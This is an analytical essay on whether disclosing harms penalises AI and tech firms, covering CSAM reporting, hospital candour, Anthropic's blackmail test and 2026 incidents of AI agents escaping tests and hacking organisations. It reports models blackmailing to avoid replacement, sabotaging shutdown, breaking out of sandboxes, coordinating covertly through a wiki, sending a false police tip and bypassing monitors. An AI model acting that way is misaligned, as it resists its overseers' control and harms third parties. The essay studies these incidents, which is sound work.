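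The legal consequences of not looking remain uncertain. In July, a federal judge dismissed a separate $32.8 billion class action, ruling that a 1996 law shielded Apple from liability (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*). West Virginia's case returned to state court the same month (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*), and Apple moved to appeal. Companies that report a lot can also be sued: New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over child exploitation on its platforms, even though Meta filed 30.6 million reports that year.

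### The same problem in AI training data

Reports from AI developers have already distorted these statistics in a similar way. NCMEC received 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million for 2025. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it used to train AI, so most of the increase does not reflect growth in AI-generated abuse. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted just over 182,000 that involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

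In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn pointed out that the reporting form has one checkbox for generative AI, which companies tick for different reasons. A developer that trained on the same images without checking them would have added nothing to the total number of reports.

Amazon's reports drew a good deal of criticism, some of it fair. They contained no information about offenders or victims that police could act on. NCMEC listed Amazon's AI division, xAI and ten other companies among those whose reports mostly lacked the detail needed to establish where an offence had happened. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley objected to how Amazon had designed its systems. Critics were therefore partly punishing Amazon for reporting badly rather than for reporting at all. According to NCMEC, both Amazon's and xAI's reports had improved significantly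 by early 2026.

New reporting rules can change the number of reports just as much. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, after a new law required companies to report it. NCMEC believes the higher figures are closer to the true scale of the problem.

### The leak of Meta's research

Meta also faced a backlash over research it had done into its own harms and kept private. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the newspaper had taken the research out of context, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the study, girls who struggled with the problem said more often that Instagram made it better than that Instagram made it worse. The criticism continued. Haugen testified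 to Congress, and in October 2023 more than 30 states sued Meta in federal court, drawing on its internal research.

In the formula's terms, Meta stayed silent and incurred F. This may suggest that Meta should have published its findings and that other companies should publish theirs. But Meta could also have avoided the leak by never doing the research, since the lawyers and journalists would then have had no slides to quote.

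Two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had drawn something like the second lesson. They said its lawyers had restricted research into the dangers children faced in virtual reality, or had kept evidence of harm out of it. Meta rejected the claims and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It could have approved that many studies and still discouraged the most awkward questions. The allegations are serious, but they don't establish how much research Meta would have done without the leak.

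### When admitting errors saves money

The best evidence that admitting a mistake can cost less than staying silent comes from hospitals. Many American hospitals long told staff to say little after a medical error, for fear that an admission would help the patient sue. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system instead began to investigate errors and tell patients what had gone wrong. It apologised and offered compensation where it thought it was at fault, but defended care that it considered reasonable.

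Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined claims against the University of Michigan Health System from 1995 to 2007. After the programme began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Average liability costs fell by about 59%. The researchers couldn't show that the programme caused these declines, partly because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years.

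A stronger study by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, followed four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme and compared them with other hospitals. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs than the comparison hospitals, most other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none of the four had worse trends afterwards. This suggests that Michigan's savings may have been unusually large. It also counts against the long-standing fear that candour would lead to many more lawsuits.

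Disclosing problems probably works better for hospitals than it would for AI developers. An injured patient usually knows that something went wrong, so the problem is already likely to come out. Some patients sue mainly to find out what happened, and an honest explanation removes that reason. The hospital can also settle with the one person it harmed. If an AI model misbehaves in an internal test, outsiders are much less likely to find out, and the developer can't settle its way out of a public backlash if it reports the problem.

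### Anthropic's blackmail test

AI developers that are open about their own operations mainly risk public embarrassment and legal trouble. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a developer could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators if it admits that its internal models work with little human oversight. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would limit the embarrassment, but they concede that regulators might still find the details concerning. They think disclosure is in a developer's interest anyway, because problems can then be fixed before they become serious incidents. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) warns that a candid report may set out what failed and when the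 engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish.

The best-known early case of a developer drawing criticism for its own disclosure is Anthropic's May 2025 release of its Claude Opus 4 model with a 120-page safety report. In one test, Anthropic placed the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it with a newer AI system and was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and they designed the scenario so that it had to either accept replacement or try to prevent it through manipulation. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair, including 84% of the time in a version where the newer system shared its values.

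Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described heavy backlash on social media. Much of it concerned a different finding in the same report, that the model sometimes alerted the authorities when it believed a user was doing something unethical. Some critics argued that the results would make customers distrust both Claude and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would respond by revealing less about their own models.

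Goldman's examples of secretive rivals don't show that this happened. Google published a thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report in April. Both events came before the criticism of Anthropic, so the criticism can't have caused them. The episode also did Anthropic no obvious financial damage. Goldman described it as a $60 billion company in May, and investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025. Anthropic might have been worth even more without the blackmail headlines, but any penalty for disclosure was small compared with the demand for its products.

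Other developers' models behaved similarly. Goldman wrote that, within days of Anthropic's report, the research group Palisade Research said OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran a similar blackmail scenario on 16 models from several companies (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models chose it much less often, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 12% and o3 at 9%, both in adapted versions of the scenario.

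Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in showing that its model wasn't unusual. It also designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the June results suggest the public had learned about Claude first because Anthropic had looked for this behavior and published what it found, not because Claude was uniquely prone to blackmail.

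OpenAI kept publishing safety findings afterwards. In August 2025, it and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, from both companies, would at least sometimes attempt blackmail to keep itself running.

Tests like these limit the advantage of staying silent, because outsiders can run them on any publicly available model, whether or not its developer wants to know the results. But outsiders can't rerun an incident that happened once on a company's own computers. If the disclosure penalty is distorting what developers reveal, the distortion should be greatest for such incidents.

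## What happened to AI developers after the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, several companies discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, Google confirmed its agents' break-ins when a newspaper asked, and outsiders exposed much of what OpenAI's agents had done. If reporting a problem harms a company more than staying silent, the companies that came forward should have fared worse afterwards.

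### How the incidents became public

The best-known incident began on 9 July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Harmonious Discourse's essay *The Courtesy Regime*, Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation by the research group METR (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

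OpenAI's admission was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, so there was a good chance somebody would trace it to OpenAI. Even a company acting only in its own interest might then have admitted its role.

Outsiders were also the first to publicly report several of OpenAI's other incidents. In September, four researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report about this, but the Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when it arrived, so it's unclear whether OpenAI reported the problem before the researchers did.

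On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then emailed a general enquiries inbox. The blog AI Central puts the delay at 84 days, roughly the time from the breach itself to the email. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before its investigation was complete.

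OpenAI announced on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, separately disclosed unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents.

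Anthropic's first report was much closer to pure self-disclosure. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. Two of the three hadn't noticed, according to Harmonious Discourse, so without the review the public would probably never have heard about at least those two break-ins.

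Anthropic reported more incidents in October. One of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. A State Department official said that Anthropic had told the department about 20 visa applications that a model had submitted through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. On 23 October, Anthropic added that during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute that summer, its Mythos 5 model had invented identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software.

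Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. It blamed a mistake by Irregular, the startup running the test. A spokesperson for Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Once Anthropic had described the fault, Irregular's other customers had good reason to check their own tests and expect questions, so Meta had less to gain from staying silent than Anthropic did.

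Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this about four months later, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, presumably counting from when Google found out.

xAI, now called SpaceXSI, doesn't appear to have reported any comparable incident. The Associated Press' timeline runs to 23 October and includes nothing from the company. Outsiders have found other security failures in its products. In November, the security firm Claroc reported that apps made with xAI's Grok Build coding tool had exposed sensitive data, including xAI's own, and that the company didn't reply until Claroc tagged Elon Musk on X, according to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. That month קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה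 של מחדלים*, described three outside studies of Grok, which found among other things that agents had tried to reach users' email and calendars after the users refused. These are real failures, but they don't show that xAI's agents have broken into another organisation.

The table summarises what became public about each company. It counts the delay from the start of an incident to the first public report.

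| Company | Incidents | Who revealed them | Delay | Official response | Effect on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal; unauthorised posts on a German wiki | Hugging Face, Australia's prime minister and four researchers, in that order | 7 days (12 until OpenAI admitted its part), 98 days and 116 days | Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and California; EU requests for information; criticism from Australia | Paused training of frontier models; delayed GPT-6.1 Astra |
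| Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations; false police tip; 20 visa applications; deception during a British test | Anthropic, though officials also spoke about the tip and the applications | At least three months for the earliest break-in; 83 days for the police tip | FTC subpoena; EU requests for information; White House demands | Changed its training to reduce misbehaviour |
| Meta | Break-in at one company | Meta | Not known | An EU commissioner mentioned it in a speech | Not known |
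| Google | Break-ins at three companies | Google, after the Wall Street Journal asked | About four months | An EU commissioner mentioned them in a speech | Not known |
| xAI | No reported break-in | No report | No report | None over break-ins; California is investigating sexual images made with Grok | Not known |

### What the authorities did

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, has the broadest investigation. A senior official told Reuters on 30 September that it was industry-wide and that the agency would demand information from major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Mint, *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*). The official also named METR, which isn't a developer but presumably knows a lot about these incidents because it investigates them. But outside groups may become more reluctant to help companies with their disclosures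 if helping brings a federal demand for information.

Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says it also asked for some marketing materials. Engadget understood that other AI companies would receive demands later, but CBS News mentioned only "third-party organizations". Google, Meta and xAI could therefore still face the same demands.

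State officials have concentrated on OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, and says it is also monitoring the rest of the industry (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

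Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in mid-October, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws, though it isn't clear how much of that case concerns the break-ins.

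OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in a speech to scientific advisers, but the Commission sent its requests for information about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. The Commission considered the information the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

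Several outlets prematurely described those requests as an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had received the replies on 24 November and had imposed no sanction. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents during testing.

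The White House responded to Anthropic's October report through its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. The group demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic and compensation for anyone harmed, and warned that it would not tolerate late reporting, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. It told all AI companies to report incidents promptly but, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, didn't explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act.

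By early December, the companies under scrutiny had mostly faced legal work, demands for documents and bad publicity. For companies of this size, these burdens are small compared with a large fine or a court order to stop work. Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI much more, but the company said that its own researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. If that was the reason for the delay, it wasn't a penalty for disclosure.

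### Did reporting bring the investigations?

The FTC had taken early steps in its investigation before OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry in the New York Times' account, which The Indian Express carried as *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. OpenAI's report therefore can't have prompted the investigation. The FTC had also questioned OpenAI about its security practices in 2023. The incidents made the matter more urgent, according to the official who spoke to Reuters, and the agency then demanded documents about them. So the disclosures may have made the investigation faster and more demanding, but OpenAI would probably have faced some version of it anyway.

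Europe provides clearer evidence of a disclosure penalty. The Commission asked Anthropic about break-ins that Anthropic had found in its own records, at least two of which the victims had missed. If Anthropic hadn't searched, or hadn't disclosed what it found, the Commission would have known to ask only if Irregular or someone else had spoken up. Exposure was so unlikely that a company considering only its own interests could reasonably have kept quiet.

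The case for disclosure looks even weaker when Anthropic is compared with Google. Each company's models broke into three organisations during tests run by Irregular. Anthropic searched for the problem and announced it within weeks of starting, while Google waited until a reporter called. Reports of the October subpoenas and EU requests name Anthropic but not Google. Google is by far the larger company, nearly twice as many American voters have heard of it, and it disclosed later, so size, fame and lateness can't explain why investigators got to Anthropic first.

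Anthropic and Google differed in other ways, though. An Anthropic model had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, which may be worse than anything Gemini did. Anthropic had also reported the police tip and the visa applications by the time the FTC sent its subpoenas. Google confirmed its break-ins only in mid-September, so investigators had less time to act on them.

Meta's case is the main reason to doubt that reporting alone attracts investigators. Meta announced its own incident, in a test with the same contractor, less than a week after Anthropic did, but it isn't among the named recipients of the subpoenas or the EU's October requests. The most obvious difference is that Meta had one known break-in, while Anthropic had three and a list of lesser incidents, and OpenAI had more still. This suggests that investigators pursued the companies with the most known incidents.

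The number of known incidents at a firm depends on how hard it looks for them, so it may not track the number that actually occurred. Anthropic's total depended on checking 141,000 test runs, just as Facebook's total of abuse images depended on scanning what people sent. Investigators would therefore have pursued almost the same firms whether they were targeting the worst offenders or the firms that looked hardest.

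California's choices fit the severity of the incidents better than whether a company disclosed them. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted attacking Hugging Face, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's subpoena went to OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack lasted for days, Hugging Face was willing to describe it publicly, and OpenAI itself called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", so it was likely to attract an investigation even without OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure mainly meant that investigators didn't have to work out whose agents were responsible.

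Officials care about late reporting, even if it doesn't explain whom they investigated. Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the Medicare breach, and the city of Philadelphia criticised Anthropic for the delay over the false tip. Such criticism ought to encourage companies to report sooner. But prompt reporting doesn't guarantee leniency. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within 12 days of the attack's start, and still faced its harshest legal consequences over that incident.

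The complaint about lateness is also fairer to some companies than to others. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for a month before it told Australia. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, yet AI Central describes this as a two-month gap because the model sent the tip in July. Counting from the incident puts companies that search their old records at a disadvantage, because those that never search them have no delay to explain.

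Some of the reaction seems out of proportion to the harm. A spam filter caught the Philadelphia tip before any investigator read it, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. AI Central compares coverage of these incidents to that of plane crashes, which are rare and dramatic and get attention while uneventful flights go unmentioned. A White House official would understandably object to an AI model filling in visa forms, whatever the outcome. But if near misses bring almost as much trouble as actual harm, companies have little reason to disclose them voluntarily.

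A more cynical view is that disclosure benefits the developer. Harmonious Discourse recounts that people suspected within days that OpenAI's announcement was partly marketing, because a model that can break into a well-defended company must be very capable. The essay finds this criticism largely correct, and warns that companies free to choose what they disclose will publish the failures that make their models look powerful and hide the ones that make their staff look incompetent. If so, reporting an impressive attack could do a company little harm, or even help it.

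Anthropic's October report is hard to explain as advertising. It disclosed that a model had sent a murder tip to a spam folder, which is unlikely to attract customers, and Anthropic published it late on a Friday night, when companies don't usually advertise. But Anthropic had already told the police and the State Department, and either could have made the matter public.

Regulators have sometimes also pressed companies for disclosing too little. On 29 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which it hasn't named. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Regulators can easily spot a missing summary because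 the law requires every company to publish one, but they can't easily spot a missing incident report, because most companies could truthfully have had nothing to report.

### The incidents that nobody can count

As of 30 October, the security company Manifold had found 59 public incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

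Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits if companies worry about rogue agents, and it decided what to count. The 70-day figure is believable, because most of the delays in the table above are longer. But it leaves out incidents that never became public, so the typical delay could be much longer than 70 days, and there is no way to work out how much longer.

Even the companies that report the most publish only a small part of what they find. In late September, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the results weren't public, and the incidents weren't known to have caused tangible harm. Many are probably trivial compared with a break-in, but the gap between tens of thousands and 59 shows how much the public record depends on what companies choose to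 release.

A British government evaluation that began on 25 July shows how silence can protect a company, at least for a while. It identified 19 events in which models did things they weren't supposed to do. OpenAI said that two involved its models and the rest came from another lab, which it didn't name. Harmonious Discourse pointed out in August that the other lab had suffered no bad publicity, because nobody knew which one it was. Anthropic's October account of Mythos 5 may describe some of the same events, since it also concerns a British government test that summer. If so, OpenAI's smaller share of the events became public months before Anthropic's larger share.

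The same essay listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers that had not reported a containment failure by early August, and warned against drawing conclusions from their silence. Meta reported its break-in on 5 August. xAI still has the cleanest record of the five, but Google's looked just as clean until September, when it emerged that Gemini had hacked three companies in May and Google had not reported it.

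## Have the less careful developers been spared?

xAI stayed out of the autumn's investigations into rogue agents, but it had started the year under investigation on three continents because of pictures made by its chatbot. Meta and the startup Character.AI had also come under heavy pressure, over what their chatbots said to children. xAI's safety grade is an F and Meta's is a D+, while Character.AI is too far from the frontier to have one. If backlash spared less careful developers, these cases should have been much milder than they were.

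### Grok's pictures of real people

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on Musk's social network X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users asked it to undress people in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok in the last week of December. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

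Officials reacted within days. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases a court order blocking the site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok that month. California's attorney general opened an investigation and told xAI to stop producing the images. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*), then opened a formal investigation.

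xAI restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced further technical limits later in the month. The three Asian governments lifted their blocks within weeks. But the limits worked only partly. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

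Punishment has been much slower than the initial reaction. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, and the Commission still hadn't reached a decision by 3 December. On that date, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that American officials were pressing Europe to enforce its platform law less strictly. Few AI companies can count on a government to lobby for them abroad, so xAI may have escaped some consequences that a less well-connected firm would have faced.

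The scandal also led to an EU ban on AI tools that undress people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December and applies to everyone. Antena 3 reported that the Commission told Google, Apple and Meta to check that their app stores and search results didn't offer such tools. Google has a much better safety grade than xAI, but it now has extra work partly because of what xAI released.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

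Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and sometimes therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) cites court documents showing that he was messaging the chatbot moments before his death and that it had encouraged him to "come home". Other families sued, and several states began investigating.

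On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) linked the change to the lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Critics thought this was too little. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families, told Bloomberg Law that the company should have had age limits from the start (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). The Kentucky Attorney General complained that children could still use another feature to set up explicit and romantic stories between chatbots.

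In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. The families had sued Google partly because it hired back Character.AI's two founders in 2024. Google had always maintained that it had no role in designing the startup's product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Plaintiffs who want to be paid have reason to sue a rich company alongside a startup, so a better-graded developer can end up sharing the cost of claims over the startup's product.

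Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month as the settlements, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company, worth $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In December it agreed to sell its platform to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, in a deal it valued at over $32 million, and to license some of its technology to Disney for $20 million. The platform sale excludes under-18s' accounts, and it still needed court approval when the company announced it in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

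Character.AI would probably have failed even without the backlash to its carelessness. According to figures from court documents in Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment*, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff between January and August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue in August was $5.3 million, so with those two expenses alone it would have been losing about $4 million a month. Its actual losses were $8–9 million a month, so legal costs and all other expenses accounted for roughly half of them. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company told the court that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

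The pressure could have hurt Character.AI in ways these figures don't capture, for example by scaring off investors who might have covered its losses for a few more years. Losing teenage users probably mattered less. About 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belonged to people who gave an age under 18, according to court documents cited in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), though some teenagers presumably lied about their age.

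The states are now worried about the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. They told the court that it was formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the preferred opening bidder, and that its owners and funding were secret. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* has since identified a venture fund, Octave, as its backer. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the restrictions on minors are voluntary, and the states fear that a new owner could reverse them. If one did, years of pressure would have moved the product from a well-known company to an obscure one without making it safer.

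### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples permitting such conversations were mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

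Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Later that month, 44 attorneys general sent a letter on children's safety to Meta and about a dozen other AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the FTC ordered Meta, Character.AI, xAI, OpenAI, Snap and Google's parent company to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

In 2025, when the FTC looked into children talking to chatbots, its list of companies included xAI, Meta and a struggling startup, but not Anthropic. It had little reason to include Anthropic, which doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude and sells no companion chatbot. A year later, the agency's first known subpoenas over rogue agents went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2025 list shows that the FTC can pursue careless developers when it can find the problem without their help.

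Meta responded by changing its products. At the end of August it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. It announced new parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

### Did the pressure slow them down?

A company can get very bad press for a year and still build its next model on schedule. The backlash argument is about which companies lead, so lost money, lost staff or delayed models matter more than product changes.

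There is little sign that xAI lost much. It announced $20 billion in new funding on 6 January, when the images were already in the news, although investors must have agreed to most of it before the scandal. SpaceX bought the company in February. By June, SpaceX was telling prospective shareholders that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million, according to Clubic. That is about 3% of what xAI raised in January, though it would ruin most startups. Grok may also have lost users, but Verasight's single survey can't show how many.

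Meta could withstand the pressure even more easily. Two months after the leak, it raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2025 to $70 billion, much of it for AI. Meta may lose some users by restricting what teenagers can do with its chatbots, but the restrictions don't require it to train a weaker model.

Character.AI was the only one of the three to collapse, but it had already stopped developing its own models, so backlash didn't remove a careless competitor from the frontier. It switched to open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others after its founders and technical leaders left, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The founders returned to Google two months before Garcia sued.

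Backlash hit less careful developers hard, but it mostly changed what they sold. Those changes benefit the people who would otherwise have been harmed. Careless firms also had to spend money and attention responding to backlash, which weakens the claim that it favours them. But this doesn't show that backlash can hold back a careless developer's research.

### Opposition to data centres

Both xAI and developers with better grades have faced local opposition to data centres. In 2024 xAI began building a huge data centre in an old appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines there in spring 2025, when xAI had no air pollution permit for them. The company argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods protested, and in June the civil rights group NAACP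 said it intended to sue.

In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. xAI also put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second, larger site, and Mississippi's regulator let it run them temporarily without a permit. The opposition brought xAI under local environmental rules and created some legal work for it, but the company kept expanding.

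In September 2025 Google withdrew its plan for a data centre in Indianapolis just before a council vote that it seemed likely to lose. It had needed the council to rezone the site, 468 acres of mostly farmland, and residents objected that the data centre would use too much water and electricity.

Local opposition stopped Google but not xAI, which has a worse safety grade, probably because Google needed permission to change how the land was used, whereas xAI moved into an existing factory and brought its own power. A case in Saline Township, Michigan, supports this explanation over one based on safety grades, since OpenAI has a slightly better grade than Google and its project there survived. The township board rejected the data centre in September 2025, but the property developer sued, the township settled, and the site later became part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme.

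The outcome seems to depend on whether local officials have a veto that will hold up in court, and on how willing the company is to build first and argue about permits later. Safety grades don't measure that willingness directly. If companies that build first also tend to be careless about AI, as may be true of xAI, then local opposition favours careless developers a little. Three cases are far too few to establish this. A company that loses one site can also usually find another.

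### Harms that everyone sees

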